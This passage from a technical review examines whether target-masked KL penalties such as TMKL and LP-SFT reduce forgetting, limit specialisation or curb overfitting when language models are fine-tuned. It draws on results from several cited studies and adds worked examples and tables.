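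Their KL divergence also differs from the one in a masked penalty in two ways. It compares the models on answers that the base model would write, while TMKL and LP-SFT compare them along the training text. It includes the target token, so a model that learns the target and keeps the other tokens' probabilities in proportion can have a large full divergence and a masked divergence of zero. TMKL protected the 0.5B model about as well as the full penalty did, although a masked penalty would leave much of the cause of forgetting unpenalised if the full divergence determined it. This suggests that changes among the non-target tokens matter more in that setting.

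### Training on the model's own answers

*Retaining by Doing* also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it explains the role of KL differently. The experiments used instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or combining numbers to reach a given total (Countdown). Forgetting was the average drop in score across the other two tasks as well as a maths test and two safety tests.

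The table compares GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with fine-tuning on answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | Trained on | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
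| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs included a reverse KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. Removing it made little difference to learning or forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. The paper therefore attributes the limited forgetting to on-policy data, meaning answers the model writes in its current state. Fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned about as well as with the larger model's answers.

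A KL penalty may still help in ordinary fine-tuning. GRPO caused so little forgetting that the penalty had almost nothing to prevent, whereas fine-tuning on another model's answers causes much more. Shenfeld and colleagues also credit on-policy data with reducing forgetting, and their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty either. The disagreement is over whether on-policy data helps because it keeps KL low.

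An appendix to *Retaining by Doing* compares forward KL on the new task with forgetting, using the two smallest models, three training methods and three tasks. Across these 18 combinations, the correlation was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation, because KL reached several hundred on Countdown and stayed below 50 on MMLU. For every model and task, GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting.

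KL was much worse at ranking the two kinds of fine-tuning. In four of the six pairings, the model with the lower KL forgot more. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on MMLU had a KL of 3.0 after learning from its own earlier answers and 9.2 after learning from the larger model's, but its other scores fell by 14.0 points in the first case and 11.9 in the second. These KL values are estimates from 100 examples, so some of the reversals may be noise. On this evidence, KL on new data can distinguish a model that has barely changed from one that has changed a lot, but it does not reliably show which of two heavily changed models has forgotten more.

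Adding a KL penalty doesn't always reduce forgetting. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on maths with a penalty weight of 0.5 and tested them on three general benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut the average loss from 4.6 points to 1.5, but all of this improvement came from a Chinese test of pronoun understanding. Scores on the other two benchmarks were lower than without the penalty. For GLM4-9B, the average loss barely changed, from 6.0 points to 6.1. For Qwen2.5-32B, it rose from 3.2 points to 3.9, even though the penalised model gained less than half as much in maths. The penalised runs used different training software, so the comparison is less exact.

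### Movement on unseen maths text

Xu and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the non-target distributions of their base and fine-tuned models on maths problems kept out of training. It was 0.50 to 0.81 after training with cross-entropy alone, depending on the LoRA variant, and 0.05 to 0.07 with TMKL. The constraint therefore carried over from the training examples to new examples of the same kind.

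Xu and colleagues point out that the result can't come from memorising the texts used to measure forgetting, because the probe contains only maths. For the same reason, the probe doesn't measure how far the outputs moved on those texts. They also note that the 91% to 92% fall in divergence is similar to the share of forgetting that TMKL prevented. But all four LoRA variants used the same penalty weight and gave similar results, so they varied too little to test whether the two quantities rise and fall together.

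Their theoretical bound has the same limitation. It relies on Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a limit on the total variation distance (TV):

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of tokens. With a KL of 0.06, TV is at most 0.17, so no group of non-target tokens can gain or lose more than 17 percentage points of the non-target probability. With the KL of 0.50 to 0.81 measured after cross-entropy fine-tuning, the limit is 50 to 64 points.

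The inequality applies to a single context, or to an average over the contexts where the KL was measured. Using it to limit the change in a Wikipedia context requires knowing the KL in that context, which the penalty doesn't provide.

The constraint can give a partial guarantee if the new text includes contexts like the old ones. Suppose 10% of the maths text resembles Wikipedia and the average KL over all the maths text is 0.06. KL is never negative, so the average over the Wikipedia-like part can be at most 0.6, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average TV there to 0.55. If only 1% of the text resembles Wikipedia, the average KL there could be as high as 6. The inequality then gives a limit of 1.7, which is uninformative because TV can't exceed 1. There is no bound for contexts that never occur in the new text, so a network could match the base model on every maths problem and still produce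 nonsense about history. Measured performance on old text shows that TMKL-trained models don't do this in practice, but the bound doesn't rule it out.

### Tokens that never appear in the new text

A model's outputs can change a lot on old text while barely changing on new text if the affected words don't appear in the new text. Suppose a model trains on Korean and its vocabulary includes the English word "parliament". This word is never the target, so cross-entropy pushes its logit down slightly at every position. If its probability in Korean contexts falls from one in a million to one in ten million, this adds about two millionths to the forward KL divergence. But the same fall in its logit could reduce its probability in an English sentence from 0.3 to 0.04, which adds about 2 to the cross-entropy when "parliament" is the correct word.

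Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that changes of this kind account for much of the forgetting when the new text has a very different vocabulary. They trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean, measured the rise in cross-entropy on English and code, and then repeated the training with selected groups of weights frozen. Freezing the parts of the output embeddings with the smallest gradients, which belong mostly to tokens rare or absent in the Korean text, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, without reducing what they learned. Freezing input embeddings with equally small gradients made almost no difference.

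The Adam optimiser can turn these small gradients into large updates. It divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size, so a tiny gradient that always points the same way can produce as large a step as a big one. Han and colleagues raised ε, a small constant in the denominator, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone, which nearly stops the steps driven by tiny gradients. This prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models generally learned Korean as well as with the original ε, although results for the smallest model varied widely between seeds.

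The effect depends on the new text. When Han and colleagues trained two Pythia models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, freezing the output embeddings prevented less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers inside the network prevented 28% in one model and 40% in the other. The damage on familiar vocabulary therefore arises mainly in the body of the network.

The effect also depends on which weights are trainable. LoRA normally leaves the output embeddings frozen. When Han and colleagues made them trainable in a LoRA run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, forgetting rose from 0.12 to 2.82 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Raising ε prevented 91% of that forgetting. If Xu and colleagues kept the usual LoRA setup, the forgetting that TMKL prevented must have come from changes to other weights.

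Forgetting isn't stored only in the output embeddings, even where they contribute to it. When Han and colleagues reversed the embeddings' shared movement after training, they undid less than 5% of the forgetting. They argue that the model adapts to this movement during training, so removing it later also disrupts that adaptation.

Han and colleagues also tested a KL penalty on the Korean text. Even with a weight of 0.1, it prevented 96% of the forgetting in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but also at least 95% of the learning. The mixed-target formula predicts a much smaller loss of learning for a forward penalty. At λ = 0.1, the training text has 91% of the weight in the mixed target, which should raise the best achievable cross-entropy by at most log 1.1, or 0.095 nats. Ordinary fine-tuning had lowered cross-entropy by 0.319. The penalty may have been much stronger than its weight suggests, for example if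 the code summed it over positions but averaged the cross-entropy. A model that learns almost nothing also forgets almost nothing, so the result is weak evidence on whether a moderate penalty on Korean would protect English.

### Tokens that contradict a confident prediction

Diao and colleagues trace forgetting to "confident conflicts", positions in the training text where the model is nearly certain of one token but the text contains another. For instance, a model might expect "ball" where the text has "truncated icosahedron". They found many such positions in training text from other sources and few in text the model wrote itself.

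In a pilot experiment, leaving out the loss at positions that ranked in the lowest 15% for both the target's probability and entropy almost eliminated forgetting. However, with a similar mask that left out the 15% of positions with the lowest entropy, whatever the target's probability, Qwen3-4B's maths average fell from 68.3 before training to 65.6, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 69.4.

Their full method therefore keeps every position but multiplies each one's loss by the entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, this cut the average drop on general benchmarks from 4.6 points to 1.0, with a maths score of 69.3. For GLM4-9B, it cut the drop only from 6.0 points to 3.9.

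Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to very large gradients at these positions, but the gradients on the logits aren't unusually large. In a conflict where the model gives the target a probability of 0.01 and a rival 0.99, the gradient vector has a length of 1.4. In an uncertain case where 20 tokens, including the target, have 0.05 each, the length is about 1.0. The two cases differ more in how far the logits must move. In the conflict, the target's logit must gain 4.6 on the rival's to draw level, while in the uncertain case they are already equal. A conflict therefore keeps producing large gradients over many steps.

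The pilot experiment doesn't establish Diao and colleagues' conclusion that confident conflicts are the primary cause of forgetting. Leaving out the tokens that conflict most with the model's predictions also reduces how far its outputs move, so overall movement could also explain the result. Confident conflicts are a less likely explanation for the forgetting in *Retaining by Doing* when models trained on their own earlier answers. Those answers should have contained few confident conflicts, because a model rarely samples a token to which it assigns a very low probability. Yet after training on MMLU, the two small models lost 14.0 and 34.6 points on other tasks.

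### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most direct test of the new-text proxy is to measure KL on old text too. Researchers could train with several values of λ, then compare the base and fine-tuned models on Wikipedia and check whether KL there falls along with KL on the maths text. Wikipedia would be used only for measurement, not for training. If the two did not fall together, and forgetting followed KL on Wikipedia, that would be evidence against the proxy rather than against the idea that output changes cause forgetting.

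Models could be trained on different answers until they reach the same KL on the new task, to test whether the amount a model changes is enough to explain forgetting. If it is, a model trained on its own answers should forget as much as one trained on another model's. The reversals in *Retaining by Doing* suggest that the two might forget different amounts.

Comparing Korean training at the normal ε and the higher one would test the effect of absent tokens. If the higher ε halved the forgetting of English but left KL on Korean text almost unchanged, that KL would be missing a major cause of forgetting. TMKL and LP-SFT should also differ on Korean. TMKL penalises, at least slightly, a fall in the share of any non-target token, while LP-SFT ignores tokens outside the base model's top ten, and in Korean contexts the top ten would seldom include English words. On UltraFeedback, extending LP-SFT's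 penalty to the whole vocabulary made little difference. That agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that output embeddings matter little when the vocabulary is familiar, but it doesn't show what would happen in Korean.

Full and masked penalties should differ most on text where the base model often confidently predicts a token other than the target. Suppose the base model gives the target a probability of 0.01 and another token 0.99, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The full KL divergence is then about 2.2, while the masked divergence is zero because the other token still has all the non-target probability. If overriding confident predictions causes most forgetting, the full penalty should protect old abilities much better. On Xu and colleagues' maths text, the two penalties protected them almost equally well, which is evidence against this being the main cause there. It could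 still be the main cause, however, because a masked penalty at other positions could limit the side effects of learning targets that contradict the base model's predictions.

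## Whether the constraint limits how far a model can specialise

Xu and colleagues make two claims about TMKL that seem to conflict. They say that masking lets cross-entropy raise the target's probability throughout training. But they also say TMKL might reduce overfitting because constraining the non-target distribution "implicitly constrains how much the model can specialize". Wang and colleagues make only the first of these claims about LP-SFT.

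Specialisation means moving towards the new data and away from the base model. A masked penalty limits the move away because it measures how far the non-target distribution has shifted. It may also limit the move towards the new data, depending on the text. The penalty doesn't apply to a token at positions where that token is the target, but it does apply at most other positions, where the same token is a non-target.

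### One continuation

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in some context. In the new data, A always follows that context. With λ = 1, the full KL penalty limits A's probability to 0.6. The masked penalty allows it to reach 1, whatever the value of λ, because B and C can shrink together in their original ratio of 1 to 3, which keeps the penalty at zero.

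The first claim is therefore correct for a single context that always has the same continuation. Wang and colleagues' comparison of four penalty designs covers this case because it considers one position with one target.

### Several continuations

Neither paper works out what happens when a context has more than one continuation in the new data. The calculation below is original and applies their loss formulas to the same three tokens. All three fit on LP-SFT's list of ten, so TMKL and LP-SFT give the same result.

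Suppose A follows the context half the time, B follows the other half, and C never does. The data distribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the base model's is still (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). With λ = 1, the optimum under the full KL penalty is the average of the two, (0.35, 0.35, 0.30).

The masked penalty makes a different comparison at each position:

- Where A is the target, it compares B with C. The base model's shares are 0.25 and 0.75.
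- Where B is the target, it compares A with C. The shares are again 0.25 and 0.75.

C is a non-target at every position. Let c be its probability in the fine-tuned model. By symmetry, A and B have (1 − c)/2 each, so the non-target tokens always have a total of (1 + c)/2, and C's share of that is 2c/(1 + c). The average gradient on C's logit is zero when

c + λ( 2c/(1 + c) − 0.75 ) = 0

The first term is the downward push from cross-entropy. The second is the upward push from the penalty, which applies while C's share is below 0.75. With λ = 1, c is about 0.295 and the model settles at about (0.353, 0.353, 0.295), almost the same as with the full penalty.

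The table shows the combined probability of the tokens that occur in the data, when training has minimised the loss.

| λ | One continuation: full KL | One continuation: masked KL | Two continuations: full KL | Two continuations: masked KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

When a context has two continuations, masking hardly changes the limit, because one comparison fixes the ratio of B to C and the other fixes the ratio of A to C. Together these ratios determine all three probabilities. As λ grows, the model returns to the base distribution, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Xu and colleagues expect a very large λ to keep the model at the base and stop it learning, which is correct here but not for a context with one continuation.

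Masking makes more difference when one continuation is much more common than the other. If A follows 90% of the time and B 10%, the full penalty with λ = 1 settles at (0.55, 0.15, 0.30) and the masked penalty at about (0.84, 0.05, 0.11). The masked penalty lets A come close to its frequency in the data but leaves B at half its frequency. This is because, at positions where A is the target, the masked penalty keeps B near a quarter of the probability not assigned to A, which is only 0.16. A masked penalty can therefore make it harder to learn the rarer phrasings in the new text.

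When the new continuations are tokens that had very low probability in the base model, LP-SFT should restrict learning less than TMKL does. Suppose A and B are two technical terms with almost no probability in the base model, and each follows the context half the time. With λ = 1, their combined probability can reach 0.50 under the full penalty and 0.59 under TMKL. Under LP-SFT it can reach 1, because neither term is among the base model's ten most likely tokens. Wang and colleagues' comparison of the two versions doesn't test this, because they trained on general instructions with mostly familiar vocabulary.

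### Shared weights

A small dataset seldom repeats a context exactly, but it does contain similar ones. One customer-service letter might contain "thanks for your patience" and another "sorry for the delay". Training that makes "your" more likely after "thanks for" probably also makes it more likely after "sorry for". The target there is "the", so "your" is a non-target and the masked penalty opposes the increase. The penalty can therefore oppose learning a token even if no other token follows that token's context in the dataset.

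Xu and colleagues analyse the effect of shared weights with an approximation that holds when the model is still close to the base. It has four steps:

1. A small change δ in the trainable weights changes the non-target logits at a position by about Jδ. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the sensitivity of each logit to each weight.
2. The masked KL divergence at that position is then about ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the base model's non-target distribution. This equals half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its base share. It is zero if all the non-target logits move by the same amount.
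3. Averaging over positions gives a penalty of ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the average of JᵀFJ.
4. Cross-entropy changes by about gᵀδ, where g is its gradient at the base model. The sum gᵀδ + (λ/2) δᵀHδ is lowest when λHδ = −g.

Doubling λ therefore halves the change in the weights. To a first approximation, perplexity on old text changes in proportion to δ, so Xu and colleagues predict that forgetting is proportional to 1/λ when the penalty is strong. The same formula implies that the model also learns less, because the improvement in cross-entropy is proportional to δ. A penalty with no gradient on the target's logit can therefore still limit what the model learns about the target.

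The result doesn't apply to a weight change that raises the target logits and shifts all the other logits at each position by the same amount. H doesn't penalise such a change, so a larger λ doesn't shrink it. Learning a single continuation in a single context is one example. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the formula to directions that H does penalise.

In a real model, probably few weight changes could raise the target logits without altering the relative non-target logits, and so avoid the penalty entirely. The LoRA run on the 0.5B model had 35 million trainable values, but it trained on about a million tokens of maths text, with about 152,000 logits at each position. Many changes might alter the relative non-target logits only slightly, however, and a moderate penalty would allow those.

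Xu and colleagues tested the prediction that forgetting is proportional to 1/λ in three runs on the 0.5B model, with λ at 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The prediction implies a slope of −1 on a log-log plot of forgetting against λ. The measured slope was −0.94 for the rise in WikiText perplexity and −1.35 for LAMBADA. They regard the first figure as direct support for the analysis and attribute the second to effects the approximation leaves out.

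Three points are weak evidence for a scaling law, especially since the slope was still changing. On WikiText, the slope was about −0.55 between λ = 0.1 and 0.3, −0.86 between 0.3 and 0.5, and −1.0 between 0.5 and 1. It may settle at −1 or keep getting steeper. On LAMBADA, the slope was steeper than −1 between 0.3 and 0.5, and even steeper between 0.5 and 1.

### The cost in Xu and colleagues' sweeps

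Xu and colleagues tested larger penalty weights when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on biomedical articles from PubMed. The base model had a perplexity of 7.18 on unseen articles. The third column of the table gives each run's improvement as a share of the improvement from training without a penalty.

| λ | PubMed perplexity | Improvement kept | Change in WikiText perplexity | Change in LAMBADA perplexity |
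|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.43 | 100% | +18.5% | +33.1% |
| 0.1 | 6.46 | 96% | +12.2% | +22.5% |
| 0.3 | 6.49 | 92% | +5.4% | +10.2% |
| 1 | 6.55 | 84% | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| 3 | 6.70 | 64% | −3.2% | −1.1% |
| 10 | 6.95 | 31% | −3.5% | −1.4% |

The masked penalty clearly limits learning here, although the effect is modest up to λ = 1. Above that value, perplexity on old text is already no worse than the base model's, so limiting learning further brings little benefit. Each row is a single run, but the model learns steadily less as λ increases.

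At λ = 1, TMKL reduces the improvement by a similar proportion in other models. With PubMed as the training text, TMKL kept 86% of the improvement in Llama-3.2-1B, 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, 81% in Mistral-7B and 78% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

These results don't follow the 1/λ law, which predicts that raising λ from 1 to 10 would cut the improvement on PubMed to a tenth, from 0.63 to about 0.06. It fell only to 0.23. Perplexity on old text should also have returned towards the base model's value, but on WikiText it moved from 2.1% below that value to 3.5% below. That shift is small enough to be chance, but at λ = 10 the model had clearly not returned to the base. The remaining changes may have been mostly ones that barely increase the penalty, or λ = 10 may still be too small for the approximation to apply.

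The 0.5B model showed the opposite pattern in some runs. Its perplexity on unseen maths text started at 3.21 and fell by 0.16 without a penalty, 0.30 with λ = 0.1, 0.37 with λ = 0.5 and 0.34 with λ = 1. A constraint that limits specialisation could still produce this result if the unpenalised model was overfitting, which is a separate question. In gentler training runs, the penalty made the improvement smaller. Perplexity fell by 0.38 without the penalty and 0.29 with it at a learning rate of 0.0001, and by 0.38 and 0.31 at a LoRA rank of 16. TMKL therefore kept 76% and 82% of the improvement, much as it did on PubMed.

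A limit on a token's probability can have little effect on perplexity. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.5 achieves 90% of the reduction in cross-entropy that raising it to 1 would. Xu and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with substantial limits on individual tokens, and they don't show that masking raises those limits. In the matched runs on the 0.5B model, the full and masked penalties reached almost the same perplexity on maths text. The calculation for several continuations predicts this, but it could also happen if training stopped before either penalty's limit mattered. Xu and colleagues measured the resources needed to train the 7B model with a full penalty, but they don't report the resulting perplexity.

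One test of TMKL used very unfamiliar text and a tiny model with about 1.5 million parameters that predicts one character at a time. The model was trained on Shakespeare and then adapted to Latin, Esperanto or Dutch with LoRA. Its perplexity on Latin fell from 73.3 to 5.6 with cross-entropy alone and to 6.0 with TMKL. Across the three languages and three LoRA variants, training with TMKL achieved 96% to 99% of the reduction in cross-entropy achieved without it. However, TMKL only partly prevented forgetting. After training on Latin, perplexity on Shakespeare rose from 4.7 to 42.7 without TMKL and to 12.2 with it.

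### More data and longer training

Xu and colleagues predict that the gap in learning between TMKL and ordinary fine-tuning would narrow with ten times as much data or a longer schedule. They argue that the cross-entropy part of the loss would grow and weaken the penalty at a fixed λ, so they recommend testing λ between 1 and 5 for long runs. They didn't run the experiment, which they estimate would take about 30 GPU-hours.

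The argument doesn't follow from their loss, because both terms are averages over positions. Ten times as much data of the same kind leaves both averages about the same, and the formula λHδ = −g has no term for dataset size. Longer training could make the limit more visible, because the penalty's gradient starts at zero and grows as the two models diverge, so a short run may stop before the two terms balance. A larger dataset also gives the unpenalised model more to learn, which might widen the gap between it and the penalised model.

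### The cost in LP-SFT's results

Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a masked penalty can also limit how well a model learns the skill being taught. In both maths (MATH-500) and programming, LP-SFT improved the model's first-try score by about 70% as much as cross-entropy did. After training on coding tasks, the average first-try score on the two programming tests rose from 35.1% to 44.8% with cross-entropy and to 41.7% with LP-SFT. These shares are approximate because the base model used a different prompt format.

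The maths result was different for Qwen3-4B. LP-SFT raised its score from 34.6% to 60.7%, while cross-entropy raised it to 57.3%. In programming, LP-SFT scored about one point lower than cross-entropy. With one seed per model, these results don't show when the penalty reduces skill, though one possible factor is that Llama had more to learn.

Wang and colleagues also varied λ between 0.1 and 1, but only for Qwen3-4B trained on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. They found little effect on tests of maths, programming or general knowledge. None of these tests measures how well the model learned to follow the instructions, so the sweep doesn't show whether a larger λ limits specialisation.

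### Learning news facts with a full penalty

A full KL penalty limited learning much more when the new material consisted of facts the model didn't know. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions about news from September 2025 and January 2026, too recent to be in its original training data. The base model answered 1.5% of held-out questions correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 36.75%. Adding a forward KL penalty with λ = 0.1 gave about the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy was well below that level with λ at 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

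The ceiling on the target's probability doesn't fully explain this result. For any λ up to 1, the training token is still the most likely token when its probability reaches the ceiling. The model always chose the most likely token, so it should still have been able to answer the training questions. But what it learned may have carried over only partly to the held-out ones.

To see how this could happen, suppose the base model gives the right name a probability of 0.001 and a wrong name 0.9, and that 80% of the change in the right name's log-odds carries over from a training question to a new one.

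| Training | Right name on the training question | Right name on the new question | Wrong name on the new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, stopped at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Full KL, λ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Full KL, λ = 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

All three models answer the training question correctly, but the last one gets the new question wrong. The 80% figure is arbitrary, and a different one would move the point where the answer changes.

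Results from Zhu and colleagues' own method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, suggest that a lower probability on the target token doesn't always mean worse learning. The method trains a model to match a slowly updated copy of itself that has the reference answer in its prompt. At positions in a tool-use dataset where this copy's next-token predictions were uncertain even with the answer available, the trained model gave the target token an average probability of 0.86, compared with 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning. Yet it scored 66.3% on held-out tool-use questions, compared with 60.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

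Label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, raised the score by at most about three points and sometimes lowered it. So it seems to matter which alternatives keep their probability, as well as how much they keep. But the teacher in this method has seen the answer, so the method's success isn't evidence that matching the original base model would work as well.

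### Learning agent tasks with a full penalty

Li and colleagues found that a weak full KL penalty did little harm to performance when they trained models on transcripts of software agents. With λ = 0.1, Qwen3.5-4B solved 57 of 89 programming tasks, compared with 59 after ordinary fine-tuning and 54 before training. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

The gap is much larger for their second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but the penalised model's shorter training could account for the whole difference. The model solved 18 tasks before training, 31 after 156 steps of ordinary fine-tuning and 16 after 32 steps with the penalty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal.

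A stronger penalty may have prevented the fixed-weight model (λ of about 1.9) from learning, as it solved only 50 tasks. At this weight, if the base model gave its preferred token a probability more than about 0.54 above the target's, that token is still the most likely one when the loss is minimised. Training could therefore leave the model's choice unchanged where the base model was confident in a different action from the one in the transcript. This would explain why the model didn't improve, but not why it did slightly worse than before, which may be chance.

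Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a masked penalty. The news questions would be a good test, because each has a single correct answer and the full penalty greatly reduced accuracy on them. If a masked penalty with λ = 1 matched ordinary fine-tuning there, the limit on the target's probability would be the likely cause of the full penalty's poor results. If accuracy fell by as much as with the full penalty, the cause would more likely be the penalty's resistance to change at other positions, where the names the model has to learn are non-targets.

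## Whether the constraint also reduces overfitting

Xu and colleagues predicted that TMKL would reduce overfitting as well as forgetting, because it limits how far a model can specialise. Their experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B partly support this. In the two most aggressive runs, ordinary fine-tuning left the model slightly worse at predicting unseen maths text, while TMKL made it better. But gentler ordinary fine-tuning did at least as well as TMKL, and the results don't establish that the model was overfitting in the runs where it got worse.

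### Rank and learning-rate sweeps

Xu and colleagues varied the LoRA rank and the learning rate in their maths experiment. For each setting, they did one run with cross-entropy alone and one with TMKL at λ = 1. The table shows the change in perplexity from the base model, whose perplexity was 3.21 on unseen maths text and 16.46 on WikiText.

| Rank | Learning rate | Maths: cross-entropy | Maths: TMKL | WikiText: cross-entropy | WikiText: TMKL |
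|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0005 | −0.38 | −0.31 | +2.95 | +0.35 |
| 32 | 0.0005 | −0.31 | −0.33 | +3.98 | +0.41 |
| 64 | 0.0005 | −0.16 | −0.34 | +5.99 | +0.71 |
| 128 | 0.0005 | +0.05 | −0.35 | +10.54 | +1.25 |
| 64 | 0.0001 | −0.38 | −0.29 | +2.39 | +0.20 |
| 64 | 0.0003 | −0.31 | −0.33 | +4.22 | +0.45 |
| 64 | 0.001 | +0.04 | −0.34 | +10.69 | +1.59 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised perplexity on unseen maths text by 0.05 at rank 128 and by 0.04 at a learning rate of 0.001, while fine-tuning with TMKL lowered it by 0.35 and 0.34. Results at the default settings had a standard deviation of 0.03 across three seeds, so the two rises are too small to show that ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse than the base. The gap of about 0.4 between the methods is far larger than the variation across seeds.

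The two bad runs probably have the same cause. Xu and colleagues scaled LoRA's weight change by the same factor at every rank. Early in training, Adam moves each trainable value by roughly the learning rate, and a higher rank sums more of these movements. Doubling the rank should therefore change the outputs about as much as doubling the learning rate. As expected, rank 128 at the default rate gave almost the same two perplexities as rank 64 at twice the rate, and rank 32 gave almost the same as rank 64 at 0.0003. The two sweeps are closer to one sweep over update size than to separate tests of capacity and learning rate.

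### Overfitting or unstable training

Xu and colleagues label both bad runs as overfitting. This is plausible, because a rank-128 LoRA has about 70 million trainable values and the training text had only about a million tokens. But they don't report the training loss, so they don't show that the fit to the training examples was still improving.

Updates that are too large could also explain the results. They can damage a pretrained model early in training, and a run of about 100 steps may be too short to repair the damage. The model would then predict even its training examples poorly. The large rise in WikiText perplexity doesn't distinguish this from overfitting, since either could come with heavy forgetting.

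Xu and colleagues attribute the rise in AdaLoRA's perplexity on unseen maths text, from 3.21 to 4.96, to "optimization collapse rather than overfit". They give no training loss for this result either, so readers can't check whether it was collapse or overfitting.

Recording cross-entropy on the training and held-out examples after each pass would distinguish overfitting from updates that were too large. If the model was overfitting, the rank-128 run should fit its training examples better than the rank-16 run, and its held-out cross-entropy should fall and then rise. If the updates were too large, the rank-128 run should do worse on both sets.

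### The same benefit from ordinary tuning

A lower rank or learning rate fixes the problem, whatever its cause, without the TMKL penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered maths perplexity by 0.38 either at rank 16 or at a learning rate of 0.0001. The best TMKL run in the table lowered it by 0.35, and the best at any penalty weight lowered it by 0.37. At Xu and colleagues' default settings, TMKL does double the improvement on the new task, as they state, with a reduction of 0.34 against 0.16 for ordinary fine-tuning, but those settings suit ordinary fine-tuning badly.

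The penalty makes the choice of settings matter less. Across the table, the improvement on maths text varies by only 0.06 with TMKL, compared with 0.43 for cross-entropy alone. This would help a developer who can do only one training run. With several runs, a developer needs only some held-out examples from the new task to find a good rank and learning rate.

Much of the forgetting remains after the same tuning. At rank 16, where ordinary fine-tuning learned the maths text best, it still raised WikiText perplexity by 2.95 (18%), compared with 0.35 (2%) for TMKL. There is therefore a much stronger case for using the penalty to reduce forgetting than to reduce overfitting.

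Results from other models fit this pattern. Phi-3.5-mini was trained on the same maths data with five LoRA variants, and TMKL gave lower perplexity on unseen maths text than cross-entropy with four of them. With standard LoRA, perplexity fell from 3.50 to 2.82 under cross-entropy and to 2.71 under TMKL. The exception was PiSSA, which reached 2.64 without the penalty and 2.69 with it, although Xu and colleagues write that TMKL was at least as good with every variant. The unpenalised PiSSA run had the lowest perplexity of all ten.

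Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on biomedical articles showed no sign of overfitting, and TMKL raised the final perplexity by 0.12 to 0.13. The penalty seems to improve performance on the new task when fine-tuning without it falls well short of what it could achieve, and to slightly worsen performance otherwise.

A lower learning rate can itself limit learning when the new material is unfamiliar. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. The model answered 53.5% of held-out multiple-choice questions correctly before training and 83.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 65.8% after training with a small learning rate. The small rate reduced the average drop in score on four general benchmarks from 9.6 points to 1.5. Xu and colleagues' maths text was much more familiar to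 the model, which may be why the lower rate did no harm there.

Prashant and colleagues also provide good evidence that protecting against overfitting isn't enough to prevent forgetting. They tuned each baseline and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score on the new task, which is the usual guard against overfitting. The ordinary fine-tuned model chosen this way still lost those 9.6 points.

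Their own method leaves the loss unchanged and sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the current training loss, so the model takes smaller steps when the loss is high. It reached 83.3% on the author questions with no average drop on the general benchmarks. With Llama-3-8B, it reached 84.3% and dropped 1.2 points on the benchmarks, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.3% and dropped 9.0 points. These results measure forgetting rather than overfitting, but they show that changing the size of the updates can achieve some of what a penalty is meant to do.

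### Whether masking helps

Masking the target doesn't explain the better maths predictions, since the full KL penalty did as well as TMKL (perplexities of 2.86 and 2.87 with LoRA, compared with 3.05 for ordinary fine-tuning). The other ways of limiting output changes that Xu and colleagues tried gave similar results:

- Masked reverse KL reached 2.89 and masked Jensen–Shannon divergence 2.88.
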